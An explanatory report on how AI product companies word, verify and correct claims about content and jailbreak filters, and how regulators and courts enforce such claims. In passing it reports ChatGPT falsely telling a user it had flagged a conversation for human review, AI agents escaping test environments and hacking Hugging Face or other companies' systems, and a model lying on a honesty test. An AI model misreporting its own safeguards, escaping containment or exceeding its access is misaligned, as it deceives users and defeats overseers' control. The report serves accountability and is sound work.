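The wording has to match how the filter works. Filters on the Gemini API block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm could be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. A company relying on these filters should not write that it "blocks the most dangerous content". On Google's cloud platform, the default method also takes severity into account, so the same threshold may block different messages there.

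### The tutoring company's claim, rewritten

The company currently claims that "every conversation is protected by content and jailbreak filters". For the product as it stands, it could write:

> On our website, a filter checks students' messages and the tutor's replies for sexual, hateful, harassing or dangerous content, but it misses some. Our phone app does not have this filter, and neither does the backup model that handles about one conversation in ten.

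Once its engineers have set both filters on all three routes and tested them, it could write:

> On our website and in our phone app, a filter checks students' messages and the tutor's replies for sexual, hateful, harassing or dangerous content. Another filter checks students' messages for attempts to trick the tutor into breaking its rules. Both filters miss some cases, and we have tested them only in English.

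| Original words | As the product stands | With both filters on | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every conversation" | "On our website", with both gaps named | "On our website and in our phone app" | The content filter misses 12,000 conversations a day now, and either filter could fail occasionally later |
| "is protected by" | "checks", "misses some" | "checks", "miss some", "tested them only in English" | "Protected" promises a result, but the company can vouch only for the check |
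| "content" | Four kinds of content | The same four | A parent might otherwise expect the filter to catch wrong answers too |
| "and jailbreak" | Nothing | "attempts to trick the tutor into breaking its rules" | The filter is off now, and few parents know the word |
| "filters" | "a filter" | "a filter", "another filter" | Only one runs now, and separate sentences let the company withdraw either |

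The second version names the website and the app because "wherever students use the tutor" could become false as soon as the company added another way to reach it. It leaves out the backup model because that would no longer be an exception.

A marketing manager may well dislike the first version. The company could instead say nothing about filters until they cover every route, which would also be honest. Either way, customers who read the old claim need to hear that no jailbreak filter ever ran.

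### A filled register entry

Suppose the company built all three routes on the Gemini API and has now turned on the jailbreak filter on each. The phone app sends messages through the company's own servers because Google's Firebase toolkit has no jailbreak setting. The register entry might look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "On our website and in our phone app, a filter checks students' messages for attempts to trick the tutor into breaking its rules. It misses some, and we have tested it only in English." |
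| Setting | Jailbreak filter at "block_medium_and_above", sent with each request |
| Routes | Website, phone app, backup model |
| Not covered | Instructions hidden in web pages the tutor reads; languages other than English (untested) |
| Owner | Ruth Haines, platform engineer |
| Evidence | Settings export, December 1, 2026; 300 jailbreak prompts on each route, of which the filter blocked 261, 258 and 263; daily test; request logs |
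| Where it appears | Home page, trust page, two app-store listings, questionnaire answers, 14 school contracts, the tutor's instructions |
| Expires | March 1, 2027, or at any change of model, vendor or route |
| If it lapses | Remove it from the website the same day and email schools within two working days |
| Open question | What happens to a message if the filter fails |
| Status | On; cleared for publication |

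Because the setting goes with each request, the company can log it beside every message and count any messages sent without it.

The daily test sends one known jailbreak prompt along each route. When the filter blocks a prompt as a jailbreak, Google returns an error code that names this reason. If the model answers with a polite refusal instead, the test fails.

The owner of a safeguard claim should be a named person with the authority to take it down. At Vanguard, people who knew about the gap in the screening did not maintain the documents that described the screening.

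A daily test should reveal a switched-off filter before more than about 40,000 conversations have gone unchecked. The expiry date is for slower problems, such as new jailbreaks that the filter misses. The three-month limit is a judgment call, and a company that changes its product every week might choose one month instead.

The website's software should also fetch each sentence from the register and block the page if the setting that sentence describes is off. This check has to read the live product's logs, since a status box that someone ticks by hand can be as wrong as the advertisement. The register would have stopped the tutoring company's original claim, because nobody could have filled in the jailbreak filter's setting.

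### Rechecking and correcting

The owner should repeat the export and the tests whenever the company changes a model, vendor or route, and finish them before students use the new version.

Vendors also change their rules. Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and dropped a blanket ban on using Claude for personalized vote targeting, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A maker of campaign software that had told customers "our vendor forbids this" would have had to correct the claim that day. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that vendors often announce new terms by email, in a pop-up or in a note on the policy itself. A pop-up reaches only the person who logs in, so someone should also regularly compare the terms with a saved copy.

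When a claim lapses, the company should take it down before repairing the filter, and then tell the people who relied on it. If a new release dropped the jailbreak filter from the phone app and the daily test also failed to run, six days might pass before anyone noticed. The notice could read:

> From March 3 to March 8, our phone app did not check students' messages for attempts to trick the tutor into breaking its rules. This affected about 48,000 conversations. The check is now back on. If your child used the app that week, you may want to look through their conversations.

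A 20-minute outage probably doesn't need an email to every parent, and a line on a status page may be enough. The company should ask whether customers would have done anything differently if they had known.

### Where false claims hide

A company can correct its home page and leave the same false claim in half a dozen other places. Sales questionnaires are the hardest to track because each answer goes to a different customer. The form may also allow only yes or no. The tutoring company should answer from the register, add the exceptions even if the form has no room for them, and keep a list of who received which answer and when.

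Trust pages, where companies list their security measures for customers, can be wrong from the start. *Delve* (2026), the anonymous account discussed earlier, alleges that the startup Delve gave the writer's company a fully populated trust page before the company had done any of the work. According to the account, the page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack) that never took place, the company had put fewer than half of the listed measures in place, and the page helped it close deals. Delve disputes the allegations, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

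IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick 5 to 10 measures at random from such pages and questionnaires and check that current evidence exists for each. This works well when many of the claims are false. If half of 40 listed measures were false, five random picks would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But if only one were false, ten picks would find it just a quarter of the time. The company should therefore check every claim about a safeguard for children and sample the rest.

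App-store listings are easy to forget because they are on another company's website. If the filter setting is in the app's own code, the claim will also be false for students who haven't updated the app, so it is safer to apply the setting on the app maker's servers.

A contract may bind the company for a whole school year, and the company cannot change it alone. It is better to promise something the company can do even when things go wrong, such as telling the district within two working days if a filter stops running.

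The chatbot can also make false claims about its own safeguards. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner whom ChatGPT drew into a delusion over about three weeks. When Brooks realized he had been deluded, ChatGPT falsely replied that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI and that it was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to flag conversations for review, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. OpenAI said the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress.

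A student might likewise ask the tutor, "Does anyone read this?" The company can instruct the model to answer only with sentences from the register, but models do not always follow instructions. So the company should test the tutor by asking such questions in many wordings, including late in long conversations. Ordinary software could recognize the most important questions and return fixed answers.

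Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their output was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety process. A company that writes "we monitor conversations" therefore needs to record who receives the alerts and what that person or team does in response.

### How much to disclose

General wording can imply more than a company can support. According to the FTC, the company behind the anonymous messaging app NGL called it a "safe space for teens" and advertised "world class AI content moderation". The agency and the Los Angeles District Attorney's office alleged that the moderation often failed to filter bullying, including predictable messages such as "You're ugly". The company settled the case.

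The FTC also pointed out that a media outlet had already reported the problem. If NGL had stated which filter ran where, it would have promised less, and its staff could have checked the claim.

But specific wording can help attackers. If the tutoring company discloses that its phone app has no filter, a student who wants to misuse the tutor will use the app. That student could find the gap anyway by trying the app, while a parent probably never would. If the gap is too dangerous to disclose, the company should shut off the app until it has a working filter. It can reasonably keep exact thresholds, test prompts and known misses private, since parents don't need them and attackers could use them.

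Naming the vendor lets a school look up the filter's documentation and the vendor's data terms. But "Protected by Google" suggests that Google has checked the tutor. "We use a filter made by Google, which we set up and test ourselves" names the vendor without implying an endorsement. The company has to correct the sentence if it changes vendors.

### Does liability reward silence?

A company that publishes precise claims gives regulators something to check. In *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, Scott paraphrases a lawyer who told TechCrunch in 2026 that an overly specific promise becomes a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. Scott says this partly explains why AI companies have published so little about what they would do if a model acted against them. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on such plans, and the highest score was OpenAI's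 3 out of 5.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made a similar objection. The law bans certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the commenter thought saying nothing was "probably even safer".

The objection is right about the incentive, as the SolarWinds ruling suggests, but silence is not always harmful. Parents would have been better off if fear of liability had kept the tutoring company from advertising a jailbreak filter it never set up. Silence is harmful when companies with working filters stop describing them, because parents then cannot tell those companies from the rest.

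A company takes less risk by reporting a dated fact, such as "On December 1, 2026, the filter was on for our website and phone app," than by promising "We will always filter every message," which it could break at any time. The dated statement stays true even if the filter is later switched off, but readers will assume the filter is still on, so the company has to update or remove the statement once the filter is off.

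Lawmakers can also make disclosure mandatory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they generally have to explain why and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not cover a tutoring company that rents a model, but its redaction rule would suit a public version of a claims register.

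Required disclosure can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and vague commitments made it hard to determine whether companies had kept them. A standard form would leave less room for vagueness, because companies would have to answer yes or no in a field such as "jailbreak filter, phone app". The Center for American Progress has called for standardized transparency reporting, but its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* found that none of six large developers had adopted its recommendations after six months.

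Another reply is to protect honest mistakes. California's ban exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exemption while narrowing the bill, and also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Under such a rule, a company that had checked its settings before publishing would have a good argument, but one that had not checked would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

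A legislature could waive penalties for companies that promptly correct a false claim. An unconditional waiver would encourage companies to publish claims first and check them only when someone complained, so the waiver should require that the company had evidence when it published, found the error itself, and told its customers within a few days. A company could use a dated claims register to prove that it met the first two conditions.

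Large customers can act without a new law. A school district, for example, can ask for the register entry before it signs a contract and treat a blank answer as a no.

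## Who answers for a false claim and who can enforce it

The tutoring company has to answer for what it wrote about its filters. Its vendor promised parents nothing, but it left the jailbreak filter off by default and probably asked few questions before selling the company access to a model. People disagree about how much responsibility the vendor bears for that.

### Vendors, deployers and the default setting

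Vendors argue that deployers know their own users, and that users' needs differ too much for one filter setting. Vendors' terms forbid certain uses, and vendors can cut off customers who break them, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. Some core protections stay on whatever the customer does. OpenAI has said that the toymakers using its models are responsible for keeping minors safe, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

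This argument is strong for the false sentence itself, because a vendor cannot practically read the advertising of every company that rents its model, while the tutoring company could check the sentence against its own settings in an afternoon.

The argument is weaker as a defense of leaving filters off. According to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, a February 2024 report by the Center for American Progress, vendors' own chatbots had extra filtering that users could not change, while companies using the same models through an API faced almost no safety requirements. The vendors evidently considered filtering worthwhile for products under their own names.

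Six months later, the Center for American Progress listed four priorities for vendors:

- Require deployers to use content safety tools, and have the tools on by default.
- Let people report harmful output to both the vendor and the deployer.
- Publish standardized reports on how many violations they find and what they do about them.
- Write complete safety documentation that deployers can easily follow.

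User reports could help a vendor discover a false claim. If a parent's complaint about the AI tutor reached the vendor, its staff could check the account and see that nobody had set the filter. In 2024, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI required deployers to forward such complaints.

The best argument for having filters on by default is that people notice when that default is wrong. When a filter rejects harmless text, customers complain and an engineer investigates, but hardly anyone complains when a filter that should be on is off, because the product runs smoothly. A vendor that knows nothing about a customer should therefore prefer the setting whose failures someone will report. Someone would also have to turn the filter off deliberately, so the company could not later say that it had assumed the filter was on.

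Turning a filter on by default does not stop a company from switching it off and advertising it anyway. Making the filter compulsory would, but a company with a better filter of its own would then have to run two. Microsoft had a compromise in 2024: customers who wanted weaker abuse monitoring had to apply, answer detailed questions about their organization, and fit one of seven narrow uses. Reviewing applications takes staff time, which may be why the other vendors did not do the same.

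### Vetting the customer

In 2026 researchers at PIRG, the consumer group that tested the AI toys, went through the sign-up process for developers at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that all but Anthropic asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

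The vendors are stricter with their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from using them, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were advertised as running on Gemini. A tutoring company that wanted to build on Gemini would have to resolve this with Google before configuring any safety filters, because the ban applies however good the filters are.

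OpenAI told PIRG in reply that its policies bind every developer, that it acts against violators, and that it runs classifiers to help detect harm to minors. A sign-up test cannot measure how well those classifiers work. A dishonest developer could lie in response to more sign-up questions, but the lie would be useful evidence later, and honest answers would let the vendor send the right filter instructions to developers building for children.

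Cutting off a customer may not work either. FoloToy, Kumma's maker, still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models when PIRG asked about it, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy might have opened another account, used a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, or made a false claim about its product.

Retailers can also vet products. Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The advocacy group Fairplay had joined more than 150 organizations and experts in asking Amazon and eBay to remove such toys. It said that a few had "slipped through the cracks" and that Amazon had not explained how approval would work. If Amazon required a dated settings export with each application, it could catch a missing filter before any parent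 bought the toy.

### When a vendor answers for a deployer's claim

The FTC's case against Rytr is its most informative on a vendor's liability, although the agency later abandoned it. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC accused it of giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and of acting unfairly by offering a service that could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering any service for generating reviews.

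In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarizes the agency's reasons. The original complaint had not alleged that Rytr created deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had dissented from the original case, arguing that it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers".

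By contrast, the FTC charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, the firms behind Cox's "Active Listening" service, because they had supplied the misleading marketing materials that Cox used. Together, the cases suggest that a vendor's risk depends on its part in the claim and what it knew. The table applies that idea to the tutoring company's vendor.

| What the vendor did | Likely risk under the FTC's current approach |
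|---|---|
| Listed the filters accurately on its website | Low |
| Left the filters off by default and documented this clearly | Low |
| Gave the company ready-made text promising that filters protect every conversation | High, as it supplied the misleading claim |
| Repeated the company's claim in a joint advertisement after its support staff saw that the filter was off | High, as it made the claim and knew the facts |
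| Told the public that every product built on its model has a jailbreak filter | High, as the false claim is its own |

No court has tested this division of responsibility for AI filters. The Rytr decision reflects one agency's view under its current leadership and does not bind state attorneys general or the courts that hear their cases.

A vendor's liability would not excuse the deployer. Cox blamed its supplier's marketing materials but still agreed to pay far more than either supplier. If a vendor had wrongly told the tutoring company that the filter was on for its account, the company might recover some losses under their contract, though such contracts often limit the vendor's liability. In its first report, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to reject a system that held only the vendor or only the deployer liable.

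### The FTC's narrower approach

The Rytr decision was part of a change in federal policy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Under the AI Action Plan that followed in July, the FTC was to review its investigations and orders and seek changes to any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta describes the result as a dual approach, in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them.

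The FTC has remained active in the second area. Besides the Cox and Workado cases, it obtained a proposed order with an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which it accused of misleading small businesses about earnings, refunds and product performance. It also reached a proposed $15.7 million settlement with FBA Machine over promises of guaranteed income from AI-run online stores, but suspended part of that amount because the defendants could not pay.

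"Every conversation is protected by content and jailbreak filters" is a statement of fact about a product, so a case against the tutoring company would fit the FTC's current approach. If its vendor left the filters off but made no false statement, a case against the vendor probably would not fit. This puts most of the responsibility on whoever makes the claim.

The FTC may also object to undisclosed filters. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's output to achieve undisclosed objectives. According to DiResta, the company can avoid this by disclosing those objectives clearly, rather than in fine print or deep in its terms of service. The proposal does not make every wrong answer a violation. But if the tutor's content filter kept blocking accurate biology lessons, the company would be safer telling parents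 that it filters such material.

In a March 2026 letter, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the FTC to use its full authority against deceptive marketing of AI toys, including by asking courts to halt the marketing while a case is under way (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They objected to unproven claims that the toys offer "academic tutoring" or are "a safe, gentle friend". They also supported the FTC's study of AI companions under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The Center for American Progress had asked in 2024 for a similar study of what vendors require of deployers. Such a study could show how many deployers leave their filters off.

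### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an organization such as a school that uses an AI system is a "deployer", and a company that puts a system on the market under its own name is a "provider". The tutoring company would therefore be a provider, even though it rents its model from another firm.

Since August 2025, vendors of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them. A year later, chatbot providers became responsible for making sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

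Much heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate what students have learned, even if only to steer their studies. A tutor that picks the next lesson based on a student's mistakes may well qualify, while one that only answers homework questions might not. A school using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

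In the example, only the tutoring company's engineers can set the jailbreak filter, so the company could not shift the responsibility to schools. If the company had given schools a switch for the filter and told them to turn it on, a school that ignored the instruction could share the blame under these rules.

The Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of a company's worldwide turnover for giving regulators misleading information. It has no general rule against advertising a filter that is off, so European regulators would rely on the older directive on unfair commercial practices.

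### When the vendor is also the deployer

OpenAI deploys ChatGPT itself, so it cannot blame another company for a missing safeguard. But a company that deploys its own models can have different safeguards on the models it releases and the ones it uses internally.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic likewise said that the Claude models that broke into three companies' systems during its tests did not have the classifiers and monitoring it applies to its released models. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded from such incidents that the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

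Companies have good reason to switch off some safeguards for a test, because a model that refuses every request to attack a computer cannot show how well it could attack one. A customer who reads that ChatGPT has certain filters also has no particular reason to think that they run in OpenAI's laboratory. The case is different if the company has told the public that it contains and monitors its experiments, because it depends on containment and monitoring when it removes a model's other protections.

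### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices. The same person said the agency planned to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was seeking information about potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further.

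If that account is right, the FTC will be able to compare the companies' advertisements with their internal records. An investigator would check the tutoring company's claim the same way. The demands are not accusations, and the FTC can investigate a company and find nothing worth suing over.

### The states' lawsuits

Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. To win, they will have to show what people understood OpenAI's statements to mean and how the chatbot failed to match that understanding.

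The suit concerns the general impression that ChatGPT was safe, so a settings export would not decide it. But if OpenAI points to particular safeguards in its defense, it may have to prove which ones were on, for which users, and when.

California sued OpenAI separately on November 16, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models but "deliberately omits or removes" them while training and experimenting. It also alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

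California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Whether the undisclosed incidents make OpenAI's public statements false depends on how complete it said its disclosures were, since a company promises less by calling its list "some recent examples" than by calling it "every incident we have found".

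Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state says OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

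The argument that other labs have the same problem could matter to a court deciding whether OpenAI was unusually careless. It is a weak answer to the claim about misleading assurances, because a company can describe a common weakness honestly.

California's other main claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. That claim is about danger and could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true, so winning on it would set no precedent for safety-washing.

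### The nonprofits' lawsuit

In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies in a California court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their most advanced models and no realistic plan to prevent harm. They are seeking court orders but no money.

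Their evidence includes the companies' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings make it harder to argue that the companies concealed the danger, but they could still support a claim that the companies' conduct is unfair.

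Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which state officials don't have to do. They may be able to, because the California Supreme Court held in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to countering the practice. The nonprofits' allegations, like the states', are unproven.

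### What California's SB 53 bans

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bans two kinds of false safety claims. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks.

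A catastrophic risk is the risk that one of certain events, such as a major cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a homework tutor's content filter falls far outside that definition, whoever makes it. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this penalty will hardly deter a company such as OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. The maximum penalty per violation is about 0.00014% of that valuation.

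The second ban depends on what a company's framework requires, and companies write their own frameworks. Gallagher describes a dispute this caused in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) for models with this classification, and that OpenAI had not met the required standard.

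OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were required, so checking a configuration could not settle the dispute. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, OpenAI broke no promise, but the promise would be worth little because the safeguards would depend on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure. The tutoring company would have the same problem if it promised to turn on a stricter filter "for vulnerable students" but had no way to identify them.

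OpenAI's report on the model also said in its introduction that the company was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the company's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI can point to page 29 as evidence of candor. A critic can reply that a qualification so far into a document, like a footnote in an advertisement, does little to correct the introduction. If California sued under SB 53, OpenAI could also argue that its interpretation was reasonable and in good faith, which the law accepts as a defense.

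Even exact numerical limits can be disputed. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

A company can also keep its most detailed promises out of the document that the law requires. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its fuller policy voluntary. The law's first ban may still apply to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

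Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for US companies' accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Both could be right about frontier risks, where experts still disagree about what a good safeguard is. It is much easier to set a standard for whether a company has turned on a filter it advertises.

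### Comparing the routes

The table compares the main ways to enforce a safeguard claim in the United States, leaving out lawsuits over physical injuries.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | A material claim was misleading or lacked a reasonable basis | An order on future conduct, sometimes refunds, and fines for breaking the order |
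| California's Unfair Competition Law, public case | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | The conduct was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | Court orders, restitution and up to $2,500 per violation |
| The same law, private case | Someone who lost money or property | The same, plus the loss | Court orders and restitution |
| SB 53 | The California attorney general | A frontier developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
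| Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising | A business that the claim harmed, usually a competitor | A false or misleading advertisement, and harm to the business | Court orders, damages and sometimes the advertiser's profits |
| Contract | The customer, such as a school district | A broken promise and a resulting loss | Damages, and possibly an end to the contract |

None of these routes normally requires proof that the company meant to deceive, so a company that believed its filter was on can still lose. But intent can affect the remedy.

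The size of a penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At California's $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million. If 10,000 Californian parents saw the tutoring company's claim and a court counted one violation per parent, the maximum would be $25 million. Courts have discretion over the amount and would probably impose much less on a small company.

The routes also differ in how soon an enforcer can see the safeguard's settings. The FTC and state attorneys general can demand records before they sue. A competitor or a parent needs some reason to think the filter is off before suing, and usually gets the records only after the lawsuit survives the first attempt to dismiss it. Public enforcers therefore have an advantage with safeguard claims, since the decisive evidence is almost always inside the company. But they have few staff and many targets, and may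 never notice a tutoring company with a false sentence on its website.

The maker of a competing tutor that had paid to set up its filters would have a stronger motive to sue. It could argue under the Lanham Act that it lost customers to a company that advertised protection its product did not have. It would need evidence of lost sales, and it would be wise to check its own claims first, because the defendant would look for a false one and countersue.

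A school district can act fastest if its contract includes the register entry, a right to see the settings export on request, and a right to leave without penalty if a listed filter was off. The district could then act without a regulator or an expert on what parents infer from the word "protected".
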